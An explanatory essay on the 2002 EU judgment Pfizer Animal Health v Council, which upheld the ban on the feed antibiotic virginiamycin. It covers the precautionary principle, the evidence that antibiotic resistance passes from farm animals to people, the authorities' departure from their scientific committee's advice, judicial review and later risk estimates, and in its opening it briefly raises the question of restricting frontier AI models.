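# Pfizer Animal Health v Council (T-13/99) and the precautionary regulation of AI

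## The ban on virginiamycin and the case against it

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Case T-13/99) is a 2002 judgment on whether public authorities in the European Union may ban a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The product was virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed. The EU's Court of First Instance (the General Court since 2009) upheld the ban even though the EU's expert committee had not advised one. The judgment set out when the precautionary principle applies, the rule of EU law that lets authorities act against a risk before anyone has fully proved its existence or extent. The same question arises for anyone who wants the EU to restrict a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) because of a harm that has not yet happened.

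### Antibiotics in feed

For decades farmers gave healthy animals antibiotics to make them grow faster. Very small doses in the feed of poultry, pigs and calves let the animals reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. According to the Spanish text of the Court of First Instance's judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the practice was also reputed to prevent some animal diseases and reduce farm waste.

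Giving antibiotics to animals creates a resistance problem because the drugs kill susceptible bacteria in the gut and leave resistant ones to multiply. The resistant bacteria can reach people through food or contact with livestock. They may then settle in the human gut or pass a resistance gene to bacteria already there, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can move between bacteria. Bacteria that resist one antibiotic may also resist chemically related drugs (cross-resistance).

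Virginiamycin had been used only as a growth promoter for more than thirty years, but it mattered to doctors because of cross-resistance, meaning that bacteria resistant to it could also resist related human medicines. It belongs to the streptogramins, and two other members of that class were human medicines. French doctors had used one, pristinamycin, for thirty years. The other, Synercid, was a newer mixture of quinupristin and dalfopristin that the United States had authorised but the EU had not. Neither drug was widely used, but both were valuable as a reserve for treating hospital infections with *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can be dangerous in patients with weak immune systems. The main treatment for these infections was vancomycin, and resistance to it was rising. If streptogramin resistance developed on farms and spread to human bacteria, the two reserve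 drugs might no longer work by the time hospitals needed them.

Specialists broadly agreed that the main cause of antibiotic resistance in people was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. Most also accepted some link with growth promoters, but they disputed how likely resistance was to transfer from animals to people and how much this threatened public health. Several expert and official meetings, including a World Health Organization meeting in Berlin in October 1997, produced recommendations on the subject. Many of the bodies involved wanted the use of antibiotics as growth promoters to end, either immediately or gradually. Both sides in the later lawsuit accepted that the transfer of resistance to streptogramins had not yet been proven scientifically.

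### From the Danish ban to the Council's

Denmark was the first to act, suspending the use of virginiamycin from 16 January 1998. Directive 70/524, the EU's law on feed additives, allowed a member state to suspend an additive on its own territory if new information, or a fresh look at old information, showed a danger to health. Denmark relied on a report by its state veterinary laboratory, which found many signs that virginiamycin selected for resistant *E. faecium* in pigs and chickens. The laboratory noted that one resistance gene, *satA*, had been found both in animal bacteria and in bacteria from hospital patients in France, and it thought it very likely that the resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. But Segnana (2002) points out in *The Precautionary Principle* that the laboratory conceded in the same report that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish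 doctors did not use streptogramins, and that Denmark's worry was that they might in the future.

Sweden's terms of accession to the EU let it keep its own ban on antibiotics in feed until 31 December 1998 and required the EU to decide before then whether to change the common rules. On 2 February 1998, Sweden asked for the withdrawal of several feed antibiotics, including virginiamycin.

The European Commission referred the Danish evidence to the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), its expert advisory body on feed additives. SCAN's opinion of 10 July 1998 went mostly against Denmark. The committee found no new evidence that resistance moved from animal organisms to those in the human digestive tract and considered Denmark's urgent measures unjustified. Danish monitoring had found no vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the country's rate of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*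 was among the lowest in Europe and North America, so Danish hospitals would not need streptogramins for years. In France and the United States, where farms and hospitals both used streptogramins, growth promotion had not affected the use of pristinamycin. SCAN was firmly convinced that any future risk would not materialise in the time needed for a full assessment, and very probably not for some years afterwards. Surveillance would meanwhile detect any significant rise in resistance.

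SCAN shared the general worry about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals, but held that a full risk assessment had to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. The Commission disagreed, as recorded in the preamble to the ban, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998). The preamble also lists findings that supported the Commission's view. The virginiamycin-resistant enterococci and staphylococci isolated from poultry and pigs all resisted the streptogramins used in human medicine as well. Resistant *E. faecium* had appeared in 22% of food from pigs and 54% of food from poultry. A Dutch farmer and his poultry carried resistant strains with the same genetic fingerprint, but the Commission treated this only as an indication because it was a single case.

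Six days after SCAN's opinion, the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, a body of member-state representatives, not independent scientists, met on 16 and 17 July. The Danish member informally passed round a study by Jacobsen and colleagues, which had observed *satA* moving on a plasmid between strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of live rats. Until then, the evidence for that transfer had come from test-tube experiments. Segnana describes the study as new evidence of transfer from animals to human beings. This overstates the finding, because the two strains were almost genetically identical, the hosts were rats, and the conditions were experimental. The study made this one step in the chain of transfer more plausible but did not show how often it happens in people.

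Denmark formally sent out the study on 27 August and in October asked SCAN to reconsider. SCAN's whole answer, recorded in the minutes of its 5 November meeting, was that the study did "not bring new information to the subject". The Council, the body of national ministers that adopted the ban, called the study "major fresh evidence".

On 2 December 1998 the Commission's draft ban failed to win a qualified majority in the Standing Committee, as the British minister Jeff Rooker told Parliament in a written answer in Hansard (1998). The proposal therefore went to the Council, which adopted it on 17 December. The contested regulation withdrew authorisation for virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate. Four other antibiotics stayed on the market: monensin sodium, salinomycin sodium, flavophospholipol and avilamycin. The Council banned an additive if doctors used the same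 substance, or if the additive was known to select for resistance to a substance doctors used, and left the rest authorised pending further work.

SCAN had not recommended a ban on any of the four antibiotics. In February 1998, after Finland banned spiramycin and tylosin phosphate, the committee had found no reason to prohibit them. It had found Denmark's case against virginiamycin insufficient, and nobody had asked it for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The Council presented the ban as an interim measure, which the Commission had to re-examine before the end of 2000 in light of new research and surveillance. The ban applied from 1 January 1999, with a grace period until 30 June in countries that had not already acted. A press report in European Sources Online put the likely loss to the industry at €180 million a year.

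### Pfizer's action

Pfizer Animal Health was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, which it made at Rixensart in Belgium and sold as Stafac. *Pfizer threatens EU over antibiotics* (Riley, 1998) reported that, before the Council voted, the company was already fighting the Danish government in court and had complained to the European ombudsman. On 18 January 1999 the company asked the Court of First Instance to annul the contested regulation. Two Spanish livestock associations and two European industry federations joined the case on its side. The Commission, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom backed the Council.

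The Council first argued that the case was inadmissible because a private company could not challenge a measure of general application. The judges held that Pfizer had standing because it had applied in September 1998 for a new authorisation of virginiamycin. Only Pfizer could obtain that authorisation, and the ban had cut the procedure short. Being the only producer would not have been enough by itself. The challenge could go ahead, but only for virginiamycin.

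On the substance, Pfizer argued that the institutions had acted out of political expediency, without a sufficient scientific basis. It also accused them of applying a "zero risk" test, which it said would soon paralyse innovation because no manufacturer can ever show conclusively that a chemical or medicine carries no present or future risk. In Pfizer's view, the authorities had to show that the risk was probable, even though it had not materialised, and society had to tolerate truly tiny risks in exchange for a product's benefits. Pfizer added that the authorities bore the burden of proof because they had already authorised virginiamycin and now wanted to withdraw it.

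The Council agreed that a withdrawal could not rest on a zero-risk test. But it argued that knowledge changes, and that a producer whose product once met the conditions for authorisation must still be able to show that it meets them when alarming new evidence appears. Both sides accepted that the evidence was incomplete. In March 1998 Pfizer had itself told the Commission that antibiotic resistance was an important public health question and that the available data, including the Danish studies, did not allow a detailed assessment of any risk from virginiamycin. Pfizer concluded that the product should therefore stay on the market, whereas the Council concluded that it should be removed while research went on.

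Pfizer also asked for the ban to be suspended until judgment. The President of the court refused on 30 June 1999, the last day of the grace period. He considered the question of when precaution justifies withdrawing an antibiotic too difficult for urgent proceedings, so he turned to the harm each side could suffer. The Court of First Instance (1999) explained in its press release that Pfizer would have had to show a threat to its existence or irremediable damage to its market share. Pfizer could still sell virginiamycin outside the EU and had not shown that the Rixensart factory would close. The ban was also an interim measure due for review, which counted against suspending it. The President weighed Pfizer's losses against the risk, which he could not rule out, that important medicines would stop working, and he gave public health precedence over economic interests. Pfizer appealed, and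 the President of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 18 November 1999.

The main action took another three years. On 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance dismissed it and ordered Pfizer to pay the Council's costs. The judges agreed with Pfizer that a purely hypothetical risk cannot justify a ban, but found that the institutions had enough evidence of a real risk. They also found that the institutions were entitled, subject to conditions, to depart from SCAN's conclusions.

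The same three judges decided a companion case that day, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), and ruled against the manufacturer of bacitracin zinc. *Alpharma* is the bolder ruling because there was so little evidence specific to the product. Sweden's own report had concluded that the available information was too scarce to assess the drug's possible risks to human and animal health, and SCAN had given no opinion on it. The court held that the institutions may act without consulting their scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found those conditions met because the institutions already had SCAN's opinions on the other antibiotics and reports from international and national bodies. The court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary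 principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), describes this as a "horizontal approach", under which the institutions could exclude all feed additives that were also used as human medicines without a separate opinion on each.

### What the law said about precaution

In 1998, Article 130r(2) of the EC Treaty listed the precautionary principle among the principles of environmental policy, but neither the Treaty nor the feed legislation defined it. The contested regulation, however, was a measure of agricultural policy. The judges linked the principle to the regulation because the Treaty made protecting human health an aim of environmental policy and required the institutions to build environmental and health protection into their other policies.

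In May 1998, during the "mad cow" crisis, the Court of Justice had already held in two cases about the EU's ban on exports of British beef that the institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. Pfizer did not dispute that the precautionary principle applied to feed additives. The parties disagreed about what the principle required, and there was no statutory text on that point to interpret.

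Pfizer therefore argued that the ban breached two Commission documents, a set of draft guidelines of October 1998 and the Communication on the precautionary principle of 2 February 2000. The Communication describes how the Commission applies the principle and separates the political choice of how much risk is acceptable from the scientific assessment of the risk. EU institutions can bind themselves by publishing guidelines of this kind, and the courts will then enforce them. But neither document could have bound the institutions when the ban was adopted in December 1998, because the draft was a working paper that one Commission department had circulated for comment, and the Communication appeared more than a year later.

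The court still used the Communication. Its stated aim was to inform people of how the Commission "applies or intends to apply" the principle, so it described existing practice as well as plans. The Commission had also told the judges that the ban broadly followed the Communication's approach, and had accepted at the hearing that parts of the text could reflect the law when the Council acted. The judges therefore treated the Communication as evidence of what the precautionary principle already meant, not as a set of rules the ban had to comply with. They asked whether the institutions had correctly applied Directive 70/524, read in the light of the Treaty and that principle. They went further on the split between political choice and scientific assessment, where they said the text could count as a codification of the law at the time.

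The Communication is weak evidence of what the law was before its publication, because the Commission was by then an interested party that had proposed the ban and intervened in court to defend it. Pfizer could hardly object, since it had relied on the document too. The court's position also had some support from before the dispute. In April 1997 the Commission had published two papers, on consumer health and on food law, that set out how it planned to analyse risks.

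## How strong the evidence of a risk must be

The judges had no statutory definition to apply, so they had to work out for themselves how much evidence a ban needs. They held that an authority may act before anyone has proved the risk, but not on a guess.

### Between proof and conjecture

Under the beef cases, the institutions did not have to wait for full proof of a risk before acting. The Court of First Instance reasoned that they therefore did not have to wait for a product to hurt someone either. Pfizer also could not demand conclusive evidence from a risk assessment, because precaution by definition applies where the science is uncertain.

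A purely hypothetical risk, based on scientifically unverified conjecture, cannot justify even a preventive measure. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance repeated the test from *Pfizer* almost word for word, saying that the risk must appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

The court also accepted, at least in principle, Pfizer's argument that an authority cannot ban a product merely because nobody has proved that it carries no risk. No feed antibiotic can be proved free of risk, so an authority with that power could ban every additive on the market. The judges added that the legislation already required authorisation before sale, which is itself one way of applying precaution. This made a ban based on a purely hypothetical risk even harder to defend.

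### Hazard, risk and what society will accept

Directive 70/524 referred to a "danger" to human health, while the contested regulation referred to a "risk". The judges decided that the institutions had to establish a risk, which they distinguished from a hazard. A hazard is any product or procedure capable of harming health. Risk is a function of the probability that using it will harm an interest the law protects. A sack of virginiamycin in a locked store is a hazard, because the drug can select for resistant bacteria, but it poses almost no risk until somebody mixes it into feed.

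Pfizer conceded that virginiamycin was a hazard and that nobody could definitively rule out harm to people. The Council conceded at the hearing that a hazard alone would not have justified the ban, because every modern medicine carries one. The parties still disagreed about whether the institutions had enough evidence to call the hazard a risk.

Society may be willing to accept a risk even when the evidence for it is strong. The court therefore split risk assessment into two tasks. Scientists assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. The political authority sets the unacceptable level of risk, which is the threshold of probability and seriousness above which it will act despite the remaining uncertainty. World trade rules on food safety likewise let each country choose its own level of protection. The EC Treaty limited the authority's choice by requiring a high level of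 health protection, though not the highest that is technically possible.

In setting the threshold, the authority may consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it would last or could be reversed, whether it might appear only after a delay, and how concrete the risk looks given current knowledge. Because the authority weighs the evidence and the severity of the harm together, it can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the harm would be severe and permanent. But it still needs some evidence, because the court made no exception for especially severe harms to its rule against acting on purely hypothetical risks.

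### Acting on an incomplete assessment

A scientific risk assessment must come before any preventive measure in a field as technical as this one. Experts identify a hazard, describe its characteristics, assess people's exposure to it and characterise the resulting risk. Sometimes the data are too poor to complete those steps, and filling the gaps could take years of research. The court held that the authority may still act, "at very short notice if necessary", when a measure appears essential given the level of risk it has deemed unacceptable. Otherwise the precautionary principle would fail in the situations it exists for. The authority must choose between waiting for better research and acting on the evidence it has.

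An authority acting on precaution still needs a risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. The experts' information must be reliable and cogent enough for the authority to understand the scientific question and judge whether the risk exceeds the level it considers acceptable. A measure without that basis is arbitrary, and the precautionary principle cannot make it lawful.

The parties disputed who bears the burden of proof when an authority withdraws an existing authorisation. The judges left the burden on the institutions but reduced what they had to prove. The institutions had to show that they had carried out as thorough an assessment as possible before acting, and that it gave them enough scientific information to conclude, on an objective basis, that virginiamycin posed a risk. They did not have to establish that the risk was real or how serious it was. Once they had met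 this standard, Pfizer had to show that the institutions had erred. A producer who can show only that harm is unlikely will struggle to do so.

### From the feed trough to the patient

Pfizer did not contest that feed use enlarged the pool of resistant bacteria in animals, or that those bacteria might also resist the streptogramins used in human medicine. It did contest the later steps, in which resistance passes from animals to people and then causes a patient's treatment to fail.

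As evidence of exposure, the institutions relied mainly on a survey of Danish shops that found resistant *E. faecium* in pork and poultry products. People were clearly bringing these bacteria into their kitchens, but the survey could not show that the bacteria had come from the animals. The origin was also uncertain in the case of the Dutch farmer who carried the same resistant strain as one of his turkeys. The bird might have caught it from him, or both might have picked it up elsewhere. Professor I. Phillips, an expert for Pfizer, called the observation impeccable but said it needed experimental follow-up.

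The institutions had two experiments on gene transfer, the live-rat study and a test-tube experiment with the same gene. Pfizer objected that using almost identical strains makes transfer easier, and that the rats lacked the gut flora of animals in natural conditions. The institutions also cited enterococci from people that carried the genetic factors for virginiamycin resistance, but again nobody could say where these had come from.

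The judges found further support in research on vancomycin. A 1997 Dutch study had found that vancomycin-resistant enterococci were common among healthy people in areas where farmers used a related drug, avoparcin, as a growth promoter. In another study that year, volunteers swallowed resistant strains from food animals, which then grew in their guts for a time. British researchers reported evidence closer to the case when they found streptogramin resistance in vancomycin-resistant enterococci from three raw chicken samples and one hospital patient. Britain had not yet licensed any streptogramin for people, while its farms used virginiamycin widely, so hospital prescribing was an unlikely explanation, although the human evidence came from only one patient.

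Wegener, Aarestrup and colleagues (1999), in *Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance*, drew the same parallel with avoparcin and warned that farms had already built up a huge reservoir of resistant *E. faecium*. They worked at the Danish laboratory whose report had supported Denmark's ban, so their article shows how that laboratory read the evidence but does not independently confirm it.

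None of this was proof, and the Council did not claim it was. When asked at the hearing what would count as proof, Pfizer named the first infection, or the first proven colonisation or gene transfer, in a human being. Another of its experts, M.A. Pfaller, wrote that it would be prudent to keep classes of human medicine out of animal feed, but only once someone had proved that resistance reached people. The judges replied that Pfizer had misunderstood the precautionary principle, which is meant to prevent such events.

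Pfizer's standard was also hard to meet in practice. Experts on both sides agreed that *E. faecium* lives almost everywhere, which makes it practically impossible to trace a resistant strain to its source. P. Courvalin, an expert for the institutions, added that nobody can observe two bacteria exchanging genes outside a laboratory. More research could have measured exposure better, but it might never have traced a case of resistance to its source, as Pfizer wanted.

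Pfizer argued that more than thirty years of use had produced no known infection with a resistant strain from animals. This is weak evidence of safety if nobody can trace the strains. The French record, which SCAN had also cited, is harder to dismiss, because pristinamycin still worked in France despite the use of virginiamycin on farms. The court did not refute this evidence, but noted that Pfizer claimed only that the link was very improbable, that other scientists disagreed, and that contrary evidence does not by itself make a finding of risk unreasonable. The Dutch Health Council, for example, had recommended phasing out antibiotic growth promoters while admitting that it did not know how much they contributed to resistance in people.

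### Protecting a drug that few doctors used

Pfizer also argued that resistance to streptogramins would do little harm even if it spread, because European doctors hardly used these drugs. The judges accepted that use was low. But the scientific experts had told them at the hearing that antibiotic resistance is practically irreversible, fading only long after farms stop using the drug, if at all. A ban imposed only once hospitals needed the drug could therefore come too late. Pfizer acknowledged that the spread of the resistant hospital bacteria had accelerated considerably in recent years.

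Pfizer pointed out that the United States had since authorised a new antibiotic, linezolid, for resistant *E. faecium*. The judges answered that the EU had not authorised it when the Council acted, and that doctors need several drugs for the same infection. They also rejected the argument that *E. faecium* mostly threatens people whose immune systems are already weak, holding that protecting patients with HIV or a transplant was a legitimate aim in itself.

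The experts may have overstated how irreversible resistance is, at least in animals. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*, a later account of Denmark's monitoring, reports that the ban affected how often streptogramin-resistant *E. faecium* appeared in chickens and pigs. This does not show how quickly resistance would disappear from hospitals, where the use of human drugs can sustain it.

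### How little evidence is enough?

The main objection to the test is that "adequately backed" does not correspond to any probability. The court defined risk in terms of probability and spoke of a "critical probability threshold", yet it let the Council act before anyone had measured how often resistance moved from animals to people. It is hard to see how an authority can know that a risk exceeds its threshold when nobody has estimated the risk. Showing that each step can happen does not help much, because the whole chain can still be very unlikely. If four steps lie between the feed and a failed treatment, and each happens one time in ten once the previous one has happened, the whole chain happens one time in 10,000.

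The court held that the threshold is a political choice limited by science. Scientists cannot determine how much danger to a reserve antibiotic a society should tolerate in exchange for cheaper meat, but the authority may act only if there is some scientific evidence of the danger. In a related defence of the precautionary principle, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argue in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and that practice can make it precise, for instance by specifying how much scientific evidence it requires.

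This is a good answer to who decides what is acceptable, but a less convincing one to whether the evidence supports any particular estimate of the risk, which is a factual question that politics cannot settle. The judges set a qualitative minimum standard for the evidence. They asked whether the studies were mere speculation or "sufficiently reliable and cogent", and did not require the Council to state a figure. The evidence on virginiamycin met that standard because several kinds of it supported the same conclusion and other expert bodies had reached similar ones. The judges did not say how much of this evidence the Council needed.

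Requiring a numerical estimate of risk would also cause problems. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines later cases in which challengers argued that EU measures protected people too little. It finds that the EU court took a "quantitative threshold approach" to challenges against regulatory acts, and argues that this was legally defensible but could not do justice to the precautionary principle. When the data are poor, an estimate may also reflect little more than the assumptions behind it, as it did when researchers tried to calculate the risk from virginiamycin.

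### What later estimates found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Synercid in September 1999 and began assessing virginiamycin the next year. *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium* (Claycamp and Hooberman, 2004) presented the agency's draft results on 23 November 2004. It estimated how many Americans a year would have an *E. faecium* infection that Synercid might fail to treat because of resistance passed on through food from virginiamycin use.

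The three models each start from different hospital data. One uses Synercid sales to estimate about 16,100 treated infections a year. If 2.2% of the bacteria were resistant, there would be 354 resistant infections. If food from treated animals caused a tenth of those, about 35 would be attributable to virginiamycin. The full simulation, which let the inputs vary within plausible ranges, gave a mean of 39.

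| Starting point of the model | Mean cases a year | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infections in intensive care | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Synercid sales | 39 | 5 to 104 |
| Hospital diagnoses of septicaemia | 9 | 1 to 21 |

The average risk was between 6 and 120 in 100 million a year for a hospital patient, and between 0.7 and 14 in 100 million for a random member of the population.

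All these figures depend on the assumption that food caused 10% of the resistant infections. Claycamp and Hooberman took the 10% from a study of vancomycin-resistant strains, used as a stand-in, and called this fraction perhaps the greatest uncertainty in their models. If all streptogramin resistance in people came from farms, the estimates would be ten times higher, or roughly 20 to 390 cases a year. They considered transfer through food "biologically plausible" but could not estimate its extent or rule out that it was zero. Resistant bacteria from animals also tended to have stronger resistance than those found in people, and different resistance genes, which did not fit the theory that the human resistance came from farms.

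Cox and Popken (2004), in *Quantifying Human Health Risks from Virginiamycin Used in Chickens*, gave lower estimates. They worked backwards from human cases because they thought that, with so little data, the result of modelling every step from farm to fork would be determined by the modeller's assumptions. They estimated that a US ban on virginiamycin in early 2002 would have prevented 1.8 treatment failures and 0.29 deaths over five years. For China, Cox, Popken and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Human Health Risks from Virginiamycin Use in Food Animals in China*, estimated that the risk was most likely zero and at most one shortened life every few decades. The animal-drug industry had an interest in this line of work. *Quantifying Human Health Risks from Animal Antimicrobials* describes how its trade group, the Animal Health Institute, developed risk models with the consultancy Cox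 Associates. This is a reason to check the assumptions behind the estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

Smith, Johnson and colleagues, in *Assessing risks for a pre-emergent pathogen*, concluded nearly the opposite, that virginiamycin had created a "credible threat" to the human drug by making strong resistance genes more common and more mobile. They expected its use on farms to have the largest effect where each carrier passes the bacteria to about one other person. This is plausible, because a strain that spreads easily in hospitals will do so without a supply from farms, and one that barely spreads will die out anyway. For strains between these extremes, a steady supply from farms could determine whether resistance becomes established. A count of infections traceable to food over a few years could miss this effect.

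On balance, the later work suggests that the danger was real but probably small. It also suggests that waiting for a full quantitative assessment, as SCAN preferred, could have taken years. Six years after the EU ban, the FDA had only a draft assessment, which still relied on an assumed value for the fraction that mattered most.

None of these estimates could have changed the outcome of Pfizer's case. A court reviewing a measure asks whether the institutions were wrong in light of the facts that "were or should have been available to them at the time", as the Court of First Instance put it in *Alpharma*. The judges therefore refused to consider any information that postdated the contested regulation, whichever side offered it. Otherwise, later research could make a reasonable ban unlawful or a baseless one lawful. Because the test includes facts that should have been available, an authority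 also cannot defend a ban by ignoring studies it could have found. Later evidence matters when the authority reviews the measure, because the court described precautionary action as provisional, pending further scientific data.

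## Scientific advice, political choice and the court's review

The court found enough evidence of a risk, but SCAN had examined most of the same evidence and considered Denmark's ban unjustified. The court therefore had to decide when politicians may overrule their scientific advisers, and how closely judges should review that decision.

### Why the experts do not decide

Two industry federations supporting Pfizer argued that an official scientific committee's opinion binds the institutions, though Pfizer itself accepted that it does not. The Council argued at the hearing that SCAN advised the Commission and that nothing in its opinion could affect the Council's position. The Court of First Instance rejected both arguments. SCAN was only an advisory body, so its opinion was not binding. But the Council had obtained no other assessment and had endorsed a Commission proposal that relied mainly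 on SCAN's analysis, so it could not treat that analysis as irrelevant.

A committee's job is to analyse the facts in light of current knowledge and answer the institution's questions. The institution then judges how much weight to give the answer by checking that the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant, and decides what to do. The judges based this division of roles on political accountability. The European Parliament supervises the Commission, whereas SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility. The court held that scientific legitimacy alone cannot justify the exercise of public authority.

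Democratic accountability does not make politicians better judges of the facts. The court limited this problem by setting standards for scientific advice and conditions for when politicians could depart from it.

Scientific advice must meet the standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The institutions must also use the best available data and the latest international research. The judges had no doubt that SCAN's opinion of July 1998 met these standards, which made the opinion harder for the Council to set aside.

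### Departing from an opinion

An institution that rejects its committee's opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can also rely on the parts it accepts. When the measure is meant to protect health, that must be the only aim behind rejecting the opinion.

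The Council built most of its case from SCAN's own analysis. SCAN had confirmed the cross-resistance and had not ruled out transfer to people. Its reassurance was based largely on conditions in Danish hospitals, but the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole EU. By SCAN's own figures, fewer than 1% of *S. aureus* strains in Denmark resisted methicillin, compared with 30% in France. The institutions also had secondary support from reports by international and national bodies. One came from a House of Lords committee, which heard many scientists, including a Pfizer employee, and recommended withdrawing growth promoters such as virginiamycin.

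Pfizer alleged that the Council had distorted SCAN's opinion. The judges compared the disputed passages of the ban's preamble with the opinion and found no distortion. They also rejected the claim that the institutions had acted only because they had to respond to Sweden by the end of 1998. The deadline may have added pressure, they said, but it was not the main reason for the ban.

It is debatable whether the Council's reasons matched the scientific level of SCAN's opinion. The Swedish report concluded that virginiamycin should be kept for medical treatment, but Sweden was asking for the ban. The judges said that a fresh scientific opinion could have been useful, though the rules did not require one. Their conclusion is easier to defend because much of the disagreement was about whether to wait for quantitative data, which was a political choice. The judges held that SCAN, like Pfizer, had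 misunderstood the precautionary principle on that point.

### The study without an opinion

The live-rat study was a harder problem, because the Council called it major new evidence and SCAN had dismissed it in one sentence. The judges rejected the Council's argument that this sentence was a scientific opinion. The Commission had not made the written request that SCAN's rules required, and SCAN had neither explained its view nor published a reasoned opinion. Without reasons, nobody could check whether the Commission had understood the committee's view or had good scientific grounds for rejecting it. If SCAN was unwilling to say more, the Commission could have set it a deadline.

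The Council also pointed out that the Standing Committee had discussed the study with help from national scientists. The judges replied that the committee was a political body and that the published summaries of its meetings contained no structured scientific analysis.

The Council therefore had no valid opinion on the study and had to meet the test of exceptional circumstances that the Court of First Instance applied in *Alpharma*.

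The court excused the Council because the institutions already knew a lot about the study's limits. SCAN had analysed the earlier test-tube experiment with the same gene. SCAN confirmed that similar strains of enterococci often exchange genes, but objected that the experiment was artificial. Pfizer had also made detailed criticisms, and the rat researchers called their result an indication, not proof, that transfer could happen in natural conditions. The institutions could therefore treat the study as a supplement to evidence that SCAN had already assessed.

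These circumstances are not exceptional in the ordinary sense, since there was no emergency and five months passed between the study's first circulation and the ban. The court came closer to reasoning that a second opinion was unnecessary because the first covered much the same ground. That is hard to reconcile with the Council's description of the study as major fresh evidence, because the study was less new to the extent that SCAN's earlier analysis had covered it.

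### What a court checks

The court could annul the ban on virginiamycin only if the institutions had made a manifest error of assessment, misused their powers or clearly exceeded the limits of their discretion. That discretion covers choosing an acceptable level of risk and, to some extent, making complex findings of fact. The Treaty gives these tasks to the institutions, so the court could not substitute its own view of the science. It questioned experts from both sides at the hearing but did not choose between them.

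In return, the court held that procedural guarantees matter even more than usual, because precaution lets the institutions seriously harm a company's legal position on incomplete knowledge. An institution must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, and give reasons clear enough for the company to defend itself and for a court to review the decision. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the two antibiotic judgments, calls the duty to carry out a scientific risk assessment "formal" precaution and distinguishes it from a "substantial" aspect.

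These guarantees did not include a right to be heard before the ban. The contested regulation was a general legislative measure, and the court held that the right to be heard in an individual administrative case does not extend to legislation. Pfizer had in any case been able to comment on the evidence.

### Whether the ban was proportionate

To be proportionate, a measure must be able to achieve its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, and not have excessive disadvantages. In agricultural policy, the court reviewed even proportionality lightly and would annul a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

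Pfizer argued that a ban on antibiotics in animal feed could not solve a problem caused mainly by overuse in human medicine. The judges answered that better prescribing would complement the ban, not replace it. The industry federations warned that the ban could backfire, because animals would fall ill more often and need more antibiotics to treat them. The best evidence came from Sweden, which had banned antibiotics in feed in 1986. Animal health suffered for about three years, but hygiene then improved, total antibiotic use on farms fell, and productivity recovered except for a 2% loss in pig farming. Sweden had a small and less intensive livestock industry, so larger producers might do worse. The judges left the policy choice to the institutions.

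The Council had not banned imports of meat from countries that still used virginiamycin, and it called the risk from those imports insignificant. The judges agreed with Pfizer that the figures did not show that the risk was insignificant. But imports amounted to only 2.3% of EU meat production, and the Council was entitled to deal with domestic farming first.

Pfizer proposed four less restrictive alternatives: controlling doses, lowering the age limit for treated animals, phasing the drug out, or waiting for more research, as the United States and Australia were doing. The court held that different societies may accept different levels of risk, so another country's decision to wait did not make the ban disproportionate. It rejected the other options because Pfizer had not shown that they would protect health, given that resistance might never fade. This was hard on Pfizer, because nobody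 could measure how much resistance a gradual withdrawal would add, for the same reason that the Council could not measure the risk itself.

Pfizer also stressed its lost sales, investments and jobs. The judges held that public health takes precedence over economic interests and can justify even substantial losses. They noted that farmers could raise animals without antibiotics, that the ban was provisional, and that most countries had a six-month transition.

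The court treated cost-benefit analysis as part of proportionality. Pfizer said that about half of EU farmers used virginiamycin, and Spanish livestock associations estimated the losses of Spain's pig and beef producers at around €30 million. Pfizer complained that the institutions had not weighed such costs. The Council accepted that it had to weigh them. The judges found that national reports, particularly the Dutch and Swedish ones, gave the Council enough material to do so, and they did not require a separate calculation.

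### Does light review let weak bans through?

Critics of light judicial review can find much to cite in the judgment. The judges rejected two of the Council's three arguments about the rat study but still allowed the institutions to use it, and they upheld the ban despite finding the Council's claim about imports unconvincing. A court that looks only for manifest errors can catch a gap in an authority's reasoning, but it will seldom reject a premise that some qualified scientists support, and on an uncertain question some nearly always do. Van Asselt and Vos (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox*, used the Pfizer case to examine the related problem of authorities that accept that science cannot settle an uncertain risk but keep turning to it for certainty.

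In the court's defence, judges are poorly placed to settle scientific disputes, but they can tell whether an authority consulted independent experts, answered their arguments and considered the relevant studies. These duties restrain arbitrary action because an authority has to put its reasons on record, where others can challenge them. If this defence is right, later courts should have annulled some measures because an authority skipped a step, whereas the critics' view implies that almost every precautionary restriction should have survived.

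### Later rulings

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), Italy relied on precaution to defend suspending trade in foods made from certain genetically modified maize, although its own health institute had found no apparent risk. The Court of Justice applied much the same test as in *Pfizer* and left the Italian court to decide whether the suspension passed.

In the paraquat case of 2007, Sweden used the precautionary principle to challenge the Commission's approval of the weedkiller as too lax. The Commission had not addressed published research on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease, and in one field study a worker's exposure had exceeded the official limit. The Court of First Instance annulled the approval, holding that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety can justify refusing it, even when the science remains uncertain.

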